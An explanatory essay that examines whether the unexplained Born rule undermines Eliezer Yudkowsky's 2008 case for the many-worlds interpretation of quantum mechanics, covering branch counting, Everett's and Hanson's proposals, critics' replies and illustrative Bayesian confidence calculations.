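# The Born-rule objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky's case for many-worlds

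## What is the Born rule, and why does many-worlds have to account for it?

Quantum mechanics is the physical theory of matter and light at the scale of atoms and below. Physicists can use it to calculate which results a measurement may have on an atom prepared in a known way, and how probable each result is. The formula for the probabilities is the Born rule, which Max Born published in 1926. Nobody disputes that the rule works, but people disagree about what happens when someone makes a measurement. According to the many-worlds interpretation, which the American physicist Hugh Everett III put forward in 1957, every possible result occurs, each in its own branch of the universe. In a 2008 series of blog posts, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that many-worlds had won the argument, but admitted that nobody knew why the Born rule should hold in it. How much this admission weakens his case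 depends on what the rule does in quantum theory and why it is so hard to derive if every result occurs.

### A measurement with two outcomes

A silver atom has a spin, a kind of built-in rotation, and measuring the spin along a chosen axis gives one of only two results, up or down. In the classic version of this measurement, the Stern–Gerlach experiment, a beam of silver atoms passes through an uneven magnetic field and splits into separate beams (McKeever and Nazir, 2026, *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*). Nobody can predict which way a single atom will go, but over many atoms the proportion that goes each way is stable.

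The wavefunction of a system is the mathematical object that attaches a number, the amplitude, to each of the system's possible configurations. Amplitudes are complex numbers. Each has a size, called its modulus, and a phase, which one can picture as the direction of an arrow. Phases matter because amplitudes add: two contributions to the same configuration reinforce each other if their arrows point the same way and cancel if they point opposite ways. Physicists call this interference. Suppose now that someone has prepared the atom's spin in the state

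√0.9 |up⟩ + √0.1 |down⟩

The amplitudes are about 0.949 and 0.316. Their squares, 0.9 and 0.1, add up to one.

As long as nobody measures the atom, its wavefunction changes by unitary evolution. This change is deterministic, and it keeps the total of the squared moduli constant. It is also linear, which means that the future of a sum is the sum of the futures of its parts. Linearity settles what a measuring device must do. If the device's pointer moves to "up" whenever the atom is definitely up, and to "down" whenever the atom is definitely down, then for the atom prepared above the result is

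√0.9 |up⟩|pointer at "up"⟩ + √0.1 |down⟩|pointer at "down"⟩

The atom and the pointer are now entangled, which means the pair has a state but neither has a state of its own. A physicist who looks at the pointer becomes entangled with them too, so one component of the combined state contains a physicist who saw "up" and the other contains a physicist who saw "down".

Air molecules and light also bounce off the pointer, and they end up in different states in the two components. The components soon differ in so many particles that they no longer interfere appreciably. This is called decoherence, and it is hard to prevent. According to *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics* (Saunders 2022), the faint microwave radiation that fills the universe is enough to cause it in a speck of dust. Both components still exist after decoherence, with the same amplitudes as before.

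Physicists only ever see one result when they make a measurement. The textbook theory, as John von Neumann formulated it, accounts for this by adding a second law for how the wavefunction changes. At a measurement the wavefunction collapses, and every component except one disappears. Which one remains is random, and the Born rule gives the probability of each outcome as the squared modulus of its amplitude, here 0.9 for up and 0.1 for down. Out of 10,000 atoms prepared alike, about 9,000 should go up, give or take a few dozen. The rule therefore lets physicists use amplitudes, which they can't observe directly, to predict frequencies they can count.

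The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Everettian Quantum Mechanics* points out that the textbook theory doesn't define "measurement", even though measurement determines which of the two laws applies. Measuring devices and observers are also physical systems, so they should always obey unitary evolution. In *"Relative State" Formulation of Quantum Mechanics*, Everett (1957) therefore removed collapse and kept unitary evolution for everything, including observers. Both components of the state above then remain after the measurement. In the modern version of his view, each component that decoherence has isolated is a branch, which behaves like a separate world. All branches are equally actual, and nobody notices the branching because no branch affects another. When readers objected that they didn't feel themselves branch, Everett replied that nobody feels the Earth move either.

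But the Born rule was part of the law that Yudkowsky removed. It gave the probabilities for the jump, and without a jump there is nothing to assign probabilities to. The numbers 0.9 and 0.1 remain as branch weights, the squared moduli of the two branches' amplitudes, but nothing in unitary evolution makes those weights probabilities.

### Probability when every outcome happens

We ordinarily assign probabilities to things that may or may not happen. In many-worlds both results happen, and anyone who knows the wavefunction knows this beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002) therefore treats it as senseless for an experimenter to ask how probable it is that she will get one result instead of the other, since for each result she will have a successor who sees it. The philosophers Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many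 Worlds*, illustrate the same difficulty with a jar of 100 marbles, 43 of them red. The fraction of red marbles is 43%, but it is not the probability of anything until somebody draws a marble, and many-worlds has nothing that corresponds to the draw.

One reply places the uncertainty just after the measurement. In a thought experiment by the physicist Lev Vaidman, the experimenter takes a sleeping pill, and while she sleeps her assistants carry her to room A if the result is up and to room B if it is down. When she wakes, before she opens her eyes, there is a fact about which room she is in that she doesn't know. Ball, in *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation Has Many Problems*, objects that this gives her nothing to say before the measurement. If she may predict that she will wake up unsure of her room, she may as well predict that she will certainly wake up in room B, because one of her successors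 will. This objection counts against predictions made before the measurement, but not against each successor's uncertainty about which room she is in when she wakes.

Even if the question makes sense, Vaidman has to add the answer as a postulate, which is that the experimenter's confidence should be proportional to branch weight. That makes it 90% for room A. She could fairly ask why, since she knows that there are two rooms with one of her successors in each, which on the face of it makes the chances even.

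McKeever and Nazir mention a theorem by Andrew Gleason, who proved that for systems with more than two independent states, any consistent assignment of probabilities to measurement outcomes must have the form of the Born rule. If branches have probabilities, the theorem greatly narrows what those probabilities can be, but it doesn't establish that branches have probabilities at all.

### Ten measurements

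Her even chances are an instance of branch counting, the rule that every branch has the same probability whatever its weight. To see what the rule implies, let her repeat the measurement on ten atoms, all prepared as before. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of results, and in many-worlds all of them occur. Amplitudes multiply along a sequence, and so do weights. The sequence of ten ups has weight 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Any one sequence with five ups and five downs has weight 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵, about six millionths. Grouped by the number of ups, the sequences look like this:

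| Ups in ten | Sequences | Share of sequences | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 176 | 17% | under 0.001% |
| 4 to 6 | 672 | 66% | 1.3% |
| 7 | 120 | 12% | 5.7% |
| 8 to 10 | 56 | 5.5% | 93% |

If every sequence had the same probability, the experimenter should expect about five ups, whatever the amplitudes were. If probability follows the weights, she should expect eight or more. Real experiments agree with the weights. The gap widens in longer runs. With a hundred atoms, 96% of the sequences have between 40 and 60 ups, but together they carry less than one part in a hundred trillion of the weight. In *The Everett Interpretation*, Saunders (2021), who defends many-worlds, calls the result of branch counting "mayhem".

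The economist Hanson (2003), in *When Worlds Collide*, turned the point into an objection. Physicists have tested the Born rule so many times that, if every world counts equally, the rule has passed in only a tiny fraction of the worlds where it was tested. Any ordinary significance test would then reject the hypothesis that ours is a typical world.

Defenders of many-worlds answer that the table must be counting sequences of outcomes, not branches. Each outcome covers an enormous number of branches that differ in some stray molecule or scattered photon. The number of branches depends on how finely one describes them, and no description is the correct one. *How Everett Solved the Probability Problem in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (Lazarovici 2023) quotes David Wallace, a leading defender of many-worlds, who concludes that the question of how many branches exist has no sensible answer. Branch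 counting also conflicts with the probability calculus. Suppose that after one spin measurement somebody makes an unrelated two-outcome measurement in the up branch only. Two of the three branches are now up branches, so branch counting raises the probability of up from one half to two thirds, although nothing has happened to the spin result. Saunders shows that no legitimate updating can produce that change.

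This eliminates branch counting as a rule, but it does much less to support the Born rule. Hanson replies that entropy is also a count of states that depends on the choice of description, and physicists still use it. A world in which tests of the Born rule succeeded is also plainly distinct from one in which they failed, however the rest are counted. A finer count would not recover the Born weights either, because, as Saunders himself shows, the ratio of up branches to down branches would depend on how the apparatus works and would be the same for any nonzero amplitudes.

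His own remedy is to divide the wavefunction into pieces of equal amplitude and count the pieces, as Ludwig Boltzmann divided the possible states of a gas into cells of equal volume. The up outcome then gets nine pieces for every one that the down outcome gets. This ratio matches the Born rule exactly and does not depend on the size of the pieces. But the result depends entirely on the pieces having equal amplitude, and somebody who doubts that weight has anything to do with probability will also doubt that pieces of equal weight should have equal probability.

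### Everett's argument from typical branches

Everett saw that he needed a way to weight branches, and he derived the squared modulus from conditions rather than assuming it. He required a measure that is positive, depends only on the size of a branch's amplitude, and is additive, meaning that if a branch divides, the measures of the parts sum to the measure of the whole. Suppose the up branch, with its amplitude of 0.949, divides into nine equal parts. Unitary evolution preserves the total squared modulus, so each part has a squared modulus of 0.1 and an amplitude of 0.316. The squared moduli sum to 0.9, as additivity requires, but the plain moduli sum to 2.85 instead of 0.949. In general, if the measure is a function g of the squared modulus, additivity requires that g of a sum equal the sum of the g's, which forces g(x) = cx for some constant c.

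Everett then applied this measure to runs of repeated measurements. As a run gets longer, the total weight of the branches whose frequencies differ from the Born rule's predictions by more than any fixed margin tends to zero. In the running example, sequences in which at most 60% of the results are up have 1.3% of the weight after ten measurements and practically none after a hundred. Everett concluded that observers in almost all branches will find the statistics that the textbook theory predicts.

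The argument depends on how "almost all" is measured. Almost all branches in a long run show about 90% ups when measured by weight, but about 50% when each sequence counts equally. Setting aside the atypical branches because their weight is tiny assumes that tiny weight means "not to be expected", which is very nearly the Born rule itself. Wallace therefore calls the argument circular. Additivity can also be questioned, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a measure based on counting a branch's descendants would have been just as consistent. Hanson adds that the atypical branches reach zero weight only after infinitely many measurements, whereas real experiments involve finitely many.

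Lazarovici thinks the charge of circularity is unfair. On his reading, Everett's weights determine which histories of the universe are typical, while the Born rule describes frequencies within a history, so relying on the weights does not assume the rule. Boltzmann explained the behaviour of gases with the same kind of reasoning, and few people call that circular. Saunders makes a related point about single-world theories, in which each measurement has only one outcome. In those theories too, the law of large numbers makes misleading frequencies improbable but not impossible, and in a big enough universe they will occur somewhere.

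The comparison is fair up to a point, but a gas has one actual history and its untypical histories are only possible, whereas Everett's untypical branches exist and contain observers. Lazarovici concedes that Everett's argument can therefore explain the Born statistics to someone who has already seen them, but can't predict what anyone will see. Everett found the only additive weight that depends on amplitude alone, but he did not show why an observer should expect to be in the branches that carry most of that weight.

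The Born rule is too central to quantum theory for defenders of many-worlds to leave it unexplained. Adlam and Barandes trace quantum theory's empirical predictions to just two sources, the Born rule and the lists of values that a measurement can yield, such as the energy levels of an atom. The energy levels determine where the lines in an atom's spectrum lie. Physicists use the Born rule to predict how bright those lines are, how fast a radioactive sample decays and how often colliding particles scatter at a given angle. Experimenters have confirmed the rule's consequences for a century, in some cases to 13 decimal places.

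That record is a large part of the reason to believe in wavefunctions at all, and advocates of many-worlds rely on it as much as anyone. But on their view there is also a branch where experimenters in the same laboratory counted 5,000 ups in 10,000 and concluded that quantum mechanics was false. A count of 9,000 is evidence for many-worlds only if the theory gives some reason to expect that count.

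## What did Yudkowsky claim in 2008, and what did he leave open?

Yudkowsky knew about this gap before he announced that many-worlds had won. It came up several times in spring 2008 on Overcoming Bias, where he was writing a long series on quantum mechanics and Robin Hanson also contributed. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's 5 April post about consciousness, "Zombie Responses", a reader called Stephen suggested that the Born rule might be an extra postulate about how experience attaches to the physical universe, particularly if the wavefunction never collapses. A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Zombie Responses* (MinibearRex 2012) quotes Yudkowsky's answer, "That is exactly right, Stephen". Yudkowsky then pointed to a proposal of Hanson's as the remedy.

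On 26 April Yudkowsky retold the problem as a fable about characters whose planet occasionally splits along a fourth dimension. One of them finds that when one side is twice as thick as the other, he ends up on the thicker side four times out of five, so the odds are proportional to the square of the thickness. Another, who speaks for Yudkowsky, accepts the data but asks what this is a probability of, since everyone ends up on both sides.

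### The admission of 1 May

Five days later, in *The Born Probabilities*, Yudkowsky put the question in terms of real quantum mechanics. Teachers often say that the squared modulus of the amplitude at a position is the probability of finding the particle there. Yudkowsky objected that an observed particle has no wavefunction of its own, because the wavefunction belongs to the whole system of particle, instrument and observer. He therefore had to explain how a ratio of squared moduli for the particle carries over to the observer.

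Take the atom from before, with weights of 0.9 for up and 0.1 for down. Until the measurement, the observer and her instrument are independent of the atom, and the joint wavefunction is a product:

(observer ready × instrument ready) × (√0.9 atom up + √0.1 atom down)

Multiplying out the bracket gives two terms but leaves the physical state unchanged. Both terms contain the same factors for the observer and the instrument, and differ only in the factor for the atom. The squared modulus of a product is the product of the squared moduli, so the common factors cancel when we compare the terms, and their squared moduli are in the ratio 9:1. In the same way, 2 × 3 × 5 and 2 × 3 × 7 are in the ratio 5:7. Because evolution is linear and unitary, each term keeps its squared modulus when the measurement turns it into a branch. As long as the "up" and "down" branches don't overlap, their weights are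 still in the ratio 9:1.

Yudkowsky concludes that the Born rule seems to be about finding yourself in a particular branch, not about where the particle is. But his derivation only concerns the sizes of branches and doesn't connect those sizes to what anyone should expect. An observer who takes the theory literally should expect to find herself in both branches every time. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know what the Born probabilities are probabilities of, and calls this "an open problem."

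Yudkowsky thought the problem was worse than it looked, because squaring is the only non-linear rule in quantum mechanics. If an amplitude triples, its weight goes up ninefold. He denied that the rule must therefore come from physics beyond the known linear laws, and his reason concerned how observers are counted. A program could output a sequence of whole numbers that encode the history of a world with conscious inhabitants. A second program that outputs the same numbers with a minus sign ought to contain just as many inhabitants. But the two outputs add up to a row of zeros, which presumably contains nobody. Amplitudes cancel in the same way, so the number of observers in the sum of two wavefunctions need not equal the total of the numbers in each.

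The analogy is inexact, as he admits, and it shows at most that a count of observers can be non-linear, not why it should follow the square of the amplitude. Decohered branches no longer cancel one another, and Yudkowsky still had to explain why a branch with three times the amplitude should count nine times as much. If a minus sign makes no difference to how many people a computation contains, then multiplying every number by three presumably makes none either. Each branch would then count once, whatever its amplitude, which is branch counting again. Yudkowsky needed a physical reason why a branch's amplitude matters to the people in it.

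### Mangled worlds

Hanson had proposed such a reason in 2003. Decoherence is never quite complete, so branches continue to influence one another slightly, and even a slight influence can overwhelm a small enough branch. Hanson writes δ for the amplitude of a small branch relative to a large one, and ε for the degree of coherence that remains between them. In the equations for the pair, the small branch's own term has size δ², while the cross terms that link it to the large branch have size εδ. The cross terms are therefore larger when δ is smaller than ε. For example, if ε is 10⁻¹⁰ and δ is 10⁻¹², they are 100 times as large. Hanson infers that the large branch then drives the small one's evolution, and that observers in the small branch either cease to exist or turn into observers who remember the large branch's history. He calls such a small branch "mangled". His argument relies on the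 conjecture that ε eventually levels off, or at least falls slowly enough for δ to drop below it.

Only the surviving branches contain observers with records of their own, so Hanson counts those and gives each the same probability. Whether the count agrees with the Born rule depends on where the cutoff lies. Experimenters record a few decoherence events, but many more go unrecorded and keep dividing branches into unequal parts, so the weights of the branches spread over an enormous range, in a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Most branches are tiny, and a small minority of large ones hold most of the weight. Hanson puts the cutoff near the "median measure", the size at which half the weight lies in larger branches. Around that point, the number of branches above a given size is inversely proportional to the size.

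In the spin measurement, the up and down branches keep dividing in the same way, but each up piece has nine times the measure of its down counterpart. A down piece therefore survives only if the measure of its up counterpart is more than nine times the cutoff. Only a ninth of the surviving up pieces are that large, so nine up pieces survive for every down piece, as the Born rule requires. A different cutoff would give different odds. If it lay halfway, on a logarithmic scale, between the median measure and the size of the median branch, the ratio would be about three to one, and experimenters would see up 75% of the time instead of 90%.

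Hanson expects the cutoff to fall in the right place because the weight of large branches lets them mangle small ones. That makes the location plausible but doesn't prove it. In a 2006 follow-up, *Drift-Diffusion in Mangled Worlds Quantum Mechanics*, he solved a model that matches the Born rule "closely, though not exactly", but he still assumed the cutoff's position and that mangling is sudden and irreversible. Hanson points out that theorists could in principle confirm or refute all this by calculation, since it involves no new physics.

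This attracted Yudkowsky because anyone who ran the equations would get observers who see Born statistics, without having to add that the squared modulus is a "degree of existence". A reader of *The Born Probabilities* replied that one would instead have to add that the number of worlds is a degree of existence. The objection is fair, although counting people equally is a more familiar assumption than weighting them by amplitude.

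The main difficulty with Hanson's proposal is its prediction that observers should find themselves where decoherence happens about as rarely as it can, which doesn't obviously fit our world. The prediction follows because every decoherence event makes branches smaller, so branches that have been through few events are more likely to survive. Yudkowsky first stated it backwards, as a prediction of many past events, until Hanson corrected him in the comments. Neither could point to evidence that our world has an unusually low rate. Yudkowsky put the chance that Hanson was right at under fifty percent, and said he would have gone much lower if he had known of an equally reductionist alternative. Hanson himself said a quarter or a third.

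Since then, no one has proved the proposal, and no refutation is generally accepted. According to *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007), it depends on "highly dubious assumptions", including that a single cutoff applies to every branch. Wallace's objection to counting branches also applies here. *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026) extends it to ratios, arguing that there is no reason to expect the ratio between two counts to stay stable as the description gets finer. If that is also true of surviving branches, Hanson's nine-to-one ratio has no definite meaning.

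Weidner's *Unified Quantum Dynamics* (2025) is the closest development of Hanson's idea. It uses very similar mathematics but changes the Schrödinger equation, the law behind unitary evolution, so that branches below a threshold vanish altogether. The right threshold then emerges from the branching process, so Weidner doesn't have to assume it. But this is new physics, which Hanson had set out to avoid. Weidner also reports Lev Vaidman's warning that removing small branches, in either version, might allow faster-than-light signals. The toy model in *Shearing Off the Tree* (2023) yields the Born rule from the unmodified equation, but there is no evidence that the result holds in general.

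### The verdict of 11 May

Ten days after admitting the gap, Yudkowsky wrote in *Many Worlds, One Best Guess* that many-worlds "wins outright given our current state of evidence" and that the debate should have ended fifty years earlier. Most people now read the post in the wording of a later book, but the verdict predates the book. The summary reposted by MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Many Worlds, One Best Guess* already includes the phrase "wins outright".

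Yudkowsky's case starts from the laws that physicists have confirmed for photons, electrons and atoms. Nobody can check those laws in detail on something as complicated as a person, but the simplest guess is that they hold for people too. A law with an exception for entangled systems heavier than one gram would fit the same data, but nobody would take it seriously. If the laws hold for people, a physicist who reads a measuring device branches along with it, and each version of her sees one definite result. The laws therefore predict our everyday experience of a single world.

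To many people the extra worlds seem to violate Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler of two theories that fit the evidence. Yudkowsky replies that they have misunderstood the razor, because a theory's simplicity depends on how many laws it has and not on how many objects those laws imply. He argues that the other worlds follow from applying the known laws everywhere, so a physicist who wants to get rid of them has to add something to those laws.

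He also argued that no single-world theory is compatible with special relativity. Suppose two experimenters, light-years apart, each measure the polarisation of one photon from an entangled pair, with their instruments set 20° apart. Each gets either result half the time, but when they meet and compare, their results agree only about 12% of the time. Bell's theorem rules out the explanation that the photons carried their results from the start and neither measurement affected the other. If each measurement has only one outcome, Yudkowsky concludes, one of them must influence the other faster than light. But in relativity there is no fact about which of these distant measurements came first. Many-worlds avoids the problem because both results occur at both ends, and nothing has to match until the experimenters meet.

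This is a problem for single-world theories. Their defenders can reply that the influence can't carry a message and so conflicts with no experiment, and some of them accept a hidden order of events that isn't part of relativity. Yudkowsky allowed that his reasoning might contain an assumption he had missed. Many-worlds also has a difficulty here, because the 12% is a Born-rule probability. In many-worlds, every run of the experiment produces experimenters who agree and experimenters who disagree, and only the branch weights favour disagreement. The observed correlations do count against single-world theories without faster-than-light influence, but many-worlds explains them only if branch weights are probabilities, which Yudkowsky had said nobody could explain.

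He repeated the admission in this post, writing that there is "no known reason for the Born probabilities". He called Hanson's proposal interesting, said he was suspicious of attempts to derive the rule from decision theory, and added his own observation about splitting and merging.

Suppose a person could copy his mind like a computer program. He enters a quantum lottery with a one-in-100-million chance of winning, goes under anaesthetic, and arranges for a trillion copies of himself to wake up if he wins and later merge into one. Across all the branches, the copies who wake as winners outnumber the losers by ten thousand to one. If every copy counts equally, he should expect to wake up a winner and remain one after the merger, so he could make himself win by choosing how many copies to make. Splitting and merging worlds can't have this effect if the Born rule holds. When a branch divides,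 its parts share its weight, so the winning branches together have one 100-millionth of the total weight however many there are, and merging them restores the original branch with the same weight.

Yudkowsky wrote that, given unitary evolution, the Born rule is the only rule under which observers lack such "psychic powers". He gave no proof, but the claim resembles Everett's result about additive weights. Yudkowsky himself said that the claim doesn't explain the rule. A universe where people could win lotteries this way would be very odd, but that doesn't explain why an observer should expect to be in a heavy branch.

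Yudkowsky hoped that a better understanding of observers, or of how brains branch, would eventually yield the Born rule from known physics. But he conceded that a new fundamental law might be involved, perhaps one whose effects are too small to detect in single particles but add up in large objects. He did not think this made a single world any more likely. He argued that physicists had no more reason to look for a law that removes every world but one than for a law that puts the Earth at the centre of the universe, and that anyone who singled out a single-world law was defending an old intuition. He thought it about as improbable that there is only one Earth as that spinning black holes violate the conservation of angular momentum. He regarded the Born rule as an unsolved problem within many-worlds that did not lower his confidence in the interpretation.

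## Does the missing derivation undercut Yudkowsky's confidence?

Yudkowsky needed many-worlds to be a clear case because he was using it as an example on which "Science" and "Bayes" give different answers. He explained this in *The Dilemma* (2008), within days of his verdict. He used "Science" to mean the ideal that scientists teach their students, in which a new theory must make a new prediction and be judged by experiment. He used "Bayes" to mean probability theory. A Bayesian gives each hypothesis a prior probability, higher for simpler hypotheses, and revises it by Bayes's theorem as evidence comes in.

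Many-worlds makes no new prediction that anyone can test yet, so the scientific ideal allows a physicist to ignore it. But a Bayesian can't ignore it, because if two theories fit the evidence equally well, the simpler one is still more probable. Yudkowsky therefore blames the rules of science rather than the physicists who followed them in rejecting many-worlds.

Yudkowsky chose physics because he thought simplicity was exact there. In medicine or economics, it may be impossible to establish which hypothesis is simplest, but he wrote that one could turn many-worlds and collapse into computer programs and "count the lines of code". If the missing derivation makes that count unclear, many-worlds is a poor example of probability theory giving a plain answer that science misses, even if many-worlds is true.

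### The exchange with Porter, Aaronson and Pigliucci

Mitchell Porter, a reader who had studied the subject, objected under the 11 May post that all the predictive power of quantum theory lies in the Born probabilities, and that without them many-worlds is just one qualitative picture of the world among several. A commenter on *The Dilemma* similarly complained that many-worlds, unlike collapse theories, can't produce the predictions. Another reader answered that many-worlds makes mostly the same predictions as its rivals. Someone replied with a hypothetical "Turtles-All-The-Way-Down" interpretation of quantum mechanics, whose inventor could hardly claim the usual predictions for it without showing how to calculate them from it.

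In 2009 Yudkowsky discussed many-worlds on video with Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who works on quantum computing. According to Yudkowsky's *Privileging the Hypothesis* (2009), Aaronson granted that no concrete evidence favours collapse or a single world, but added that such evidence might still turn up and that many-worlds had yet to answer the question of the Born probabilities. Aaronson's *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2009) fits this account. He accepted that decoherence explains why large objects show no interference, but thought it an open question whether that was enough to connect the theory with what people experience. He also said that, unlike Yudkowsky, he didn't consider many-worlds as settled as evolution.

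Yudkowsky replied with a story about a murder in a city of a million people. The police have no clues, and a detective suggests that they consider Mortimer Snodgrass. Most of the work in finding a murderer is narrowing down the million, so a detective who names Mortimer without evidence has skipped nearly all of it. Yudkowsky called this mistake "privileging the hypothesis" and accused Aaronson of it. He wrote that there must be "a trillion better ways" to explain the Born rule than collapse, since collapse would be the only law in physics that is non-linear, discontinuous and faster than light. He argued that people think of collapse only because physicists happened to propose it first.

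Porter published a rebuttal the same month. He pointed out that the million suspects are all alike, but interpretations of quantum mechanics differ greatly, and nobody had put them into a common mathematical form to compare their simplicity. He also argued that an electron's wavefunction may have two components without there being two of anything, and that amplitudes may follow from the ordinary probabilities of some deeper theory with one world. His verdict on many-worlds was "not proven". Yudkowsky answered that the remaining uncertainty was about which law of the normal kind explains the Born rule, and that none of it should "slop over" to single-world theories.

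The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2010), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on Bayes and science*, objected instead that Yudkowsky had given no argument for preferring many-worlds, and that Bayes's theorem couldn't settle the matter because the data don't favour either theory. The first objection is partly unfair, because Pigliucci had read three posts and stopped before the ones that contain the argument. Yudkowsky would agree about the data, and would say that the choice must then depend on the priors. Pigliucci did not mention the Born rule, but one of his commenters did, and warned that if nobody can derive a probability rule from the rest of the theory, many-worlds makes no predictions at all.

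In *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism* (August 2012), Aaronson agreed that many-worlds is the straightforward reading of quantum mechanics for anyone who applies it to the whole universe and assumes that no later discovery will change the picture. But he called the inference "brittle", because physicists can already describe discoveries that would make it reasonable to favour our world over the other branches, whereas no plausible discovery would put the Earth back at the centre of the solar system. His list includes "any physical account of the origin of the Born rule". This is too strong, because Hanson's mangled worlds would be such an account and would still leave a vast number of worlds. Some accounts would favour a single world, though, so the search for the rule's origin could lead to that conclusion.

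By the time of his last contribution, *Debugging the Quantum Physics Sequence*, also from 2012, Porter had narrowed his criticism. He still disagreed with many-worlds, but he wrote that the serious error was to call it obviously correct, and that Yudkowsky could do so only because he had reduced the debate to a choice between Everett and collapse. Some readers drew conclusions about Yudkowsky himself. The first commenter on Aaronson's 2009 post, for example, found him very confident about things nobody had ever seen, "be it strong AI or other worlds".

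### Counting the lines of code

Yudkowsky's remark about programs is based on Solomonoff induction, which treats each hypothesis as a program that outputs the observations. Each extra bit of length halves a program's prior probability, so a program ten bits shorter than its rival has about a thousand times the prior probability.

A program for many-worlds needs only code for unitary evolution, while a program for the textbook theory also needs code for collapse, so many-worlds is simpler by this measure.

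But the shorter program outputs a wavefunction, which nobody observes. An experimenter sees a list of results, such as up, up, down, up. A participant in a 2012 thread on LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's blog posts, objected that "simulating the wave dynamics is not enough" (*Scott Aaronson's cautious optimism for the MWI*). The programmer must add something that yields events with the right frequencies, such as a step that picks one history at random by the Born rule or copies worlds in the Born proportions.

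In a run of 10,000 atoms prepared as before, about 9,000 go up. If the program treats all sequences of results alike, it needs 10,000 bits to single out the one the experimenter recorded. If it weights sequences by the Born rule, it needs only about 4,700, because likelier sequences get shorter codes. The rule takes a line or two to write and saves about 5,300 bits on this experiment alone. So a program meant to predict observations must contain the Born rule or something that implies it.

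With the Born rule put back, the many-worlds program evolves the wavefunction, picks a branch by its weight and prints what an observer there sees. That makes it much closer to the textbook program, though it still doesn't need code to recognise measurements or delete the other branches. It does need instructions for finding observers and branches inside a wavefunction, and decoherence separates branches only approximately. Nobody knows how long those instructions are. Yudkowsky's post doesn't include either program, and a commenter told him at the time that the length of any program also depends on the programming language.

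A defender can reply that the laws only have to describe how the universe evolves, and that what observers experience within it is a separate question. This is a fair reason for giving many-worlds a high prior. But a Bayesian also needs the probability that each theory gives to the evidence, and many-worlds doesn't provide one without the Born rule. Many-worlds is probably still simpler than textbook collapse once the rule is added back, but this is a much weaker claim than saying that anyone can settle the matter by counting lines.

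### Do the rival theories have the same gap?

Collapse theories don't derive the Born rule either. The textbook theory includes it as a postulate. Spontaneous-collapse theories, which alter the Schrödinger equation so that wavefunctions occasionally collapse by themselves, build the rule into the chances of each collapse. It therefore seems unfair to demand a derivation from many-worlds alone.

The reply is that collapse theorists write the Born rule into their theory, which then gives a 90% chance to something that may or may not happen. The case for many-worlds was that one could delete this part of the theory and lose nothing. Its advocates can't leave the rule out when they measure simplicity and then use it to make predictions. They could add it as a postulate, as their rivals do, provided that it makes sense to postulate probabilities for outcomes that all occur. Both theories would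 then assume the rule without deriving it, but many-worlds would lose part of its advantage in simplicity.

This comparison also leaves out the single-world theories that have no collapse. In David Bohm's theory, particles always have definite positions and the wavefunction steers them. The wavefunction always evolves unitarily, so most of Yudkowsky's complaints about collapse don't apply, although the steering does involve faster-than-light influences. Probability in this theory is ordinary ignorance of where the particles started. Bohm's followers usually assume that the starting positions are distributed by the squared modulus, so they too assume the Born rule without deriving it, but it is clear what the probabilities refer to.

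Yudkowsky responded to Bohm's theory in the comments to his post of 11 May. He argued that the wavefunction affects the particles but isn't affected by them, so if it contains patterns complex enough to be people, those people couldn't know that the particles existed. This is a serious objection for anyone who thinks that the right pattern is enough to make a person. A Bohmian will deny that and say that people consist of particles. The dispute is then about what a person is, which can't be resolved by counting lines of code.

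Porter preferred to cite retrocausal theories, such as the physicist John Cramer's transactional interpretation. These theories have one world, in which causes run backward in time as well as forward, so a measurement on one particle can affect its distant partner through their common past without anything going faster than light. Porter admitted that these theories have no exact derivation of the Born rule, but said the same of many-worlds. He also saw a comparable hint of a derivation in retrocausal theories, since the squared modulus is the amplitude multiplied by its complex conjugate, and conjugation corresponds to reversing time.

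A commenter replied with an objection from the philosopher Tim Maudlin. Cramer's theory relies on signals that detectors send back in time to the source. Maudlin imagined a detector that moves into the particle's path only if another detector has registered nothing, so whether it sends a signal depends on a result that the signals are supposed to help determine. Cramer's theory may well fail for this reason. But Porter needed the theory only to show that there were more than two interpretations to choose from, and wasn't defending it as true.

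These rivals also weaken the comparison with Mortimer Snodgrass, whom the detective had no reason to name. A physicist has a reason to take Bohm's theory seriously, because it has exact equations and reproduces the predictions of ordinary quantum mechanics.

### How much confidence should the gap cost?

Yudkowsky gave no figure for his confidence, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose somebody who hasn't considered the missing derivation is 95% sure of many-worlds, which is odds of 19 to 1. Suppose also that if many-worlds is false, certainly nobody will have found an accepted derivation of the Born rule from it. The effect on confidence then depends on how likely it is that the derivation would still be missing if many-worlds were true. If that probability is 0.5, the odds halve to 9.5 to 1 and confidence drops to about 90%. If it is 0.1, the odds drop to 1.9 to 1 and confidence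 to about 66%.

People disagree about how likely a gap would be if many-worlds were true. Yudkowsky expected the answer to need a better understanding of observers than anyone has, so fifty years of failure would be no surprise. If the chance is 0.9, confidence barely moves. His critics think that a theory offered as complete should provide its own probabilities, and that fifty years was long enough to find them. Assuming that a gap is certain if many-worlds is false also favours the critics. Whether the Born rule follows from many-worlds is partly a question of mathematics, so it could have an accepted answer even if there were only one world. If the chance of a gap is 0.8 when many-worlds is false and 0.5 when it is true, confidence falls only to 92%.

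The starting figure matters more. In 2012, Aaronson put the odds at roughly even that quantum mechanics stays linear up to the scale of everyday life, as many-worlds requires. Starting from even odds, chances of 0.5 and 0.1 give 33% and 9%.

The same arithmetic can test Yudkowsky's claim that doubt about the rule shouldn't slop over to single-world theories. Divide the 95% into a version of many-worlds that needs only the known laws and a version with a further law that supplies the Born rule:

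| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of no derivation | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-worlds, known laws only | 85% | 0.2 | 53% |
| Many-worlds with a further law | 10% | 1 | 31% |
| A single world | 5% | 1 | 16% |

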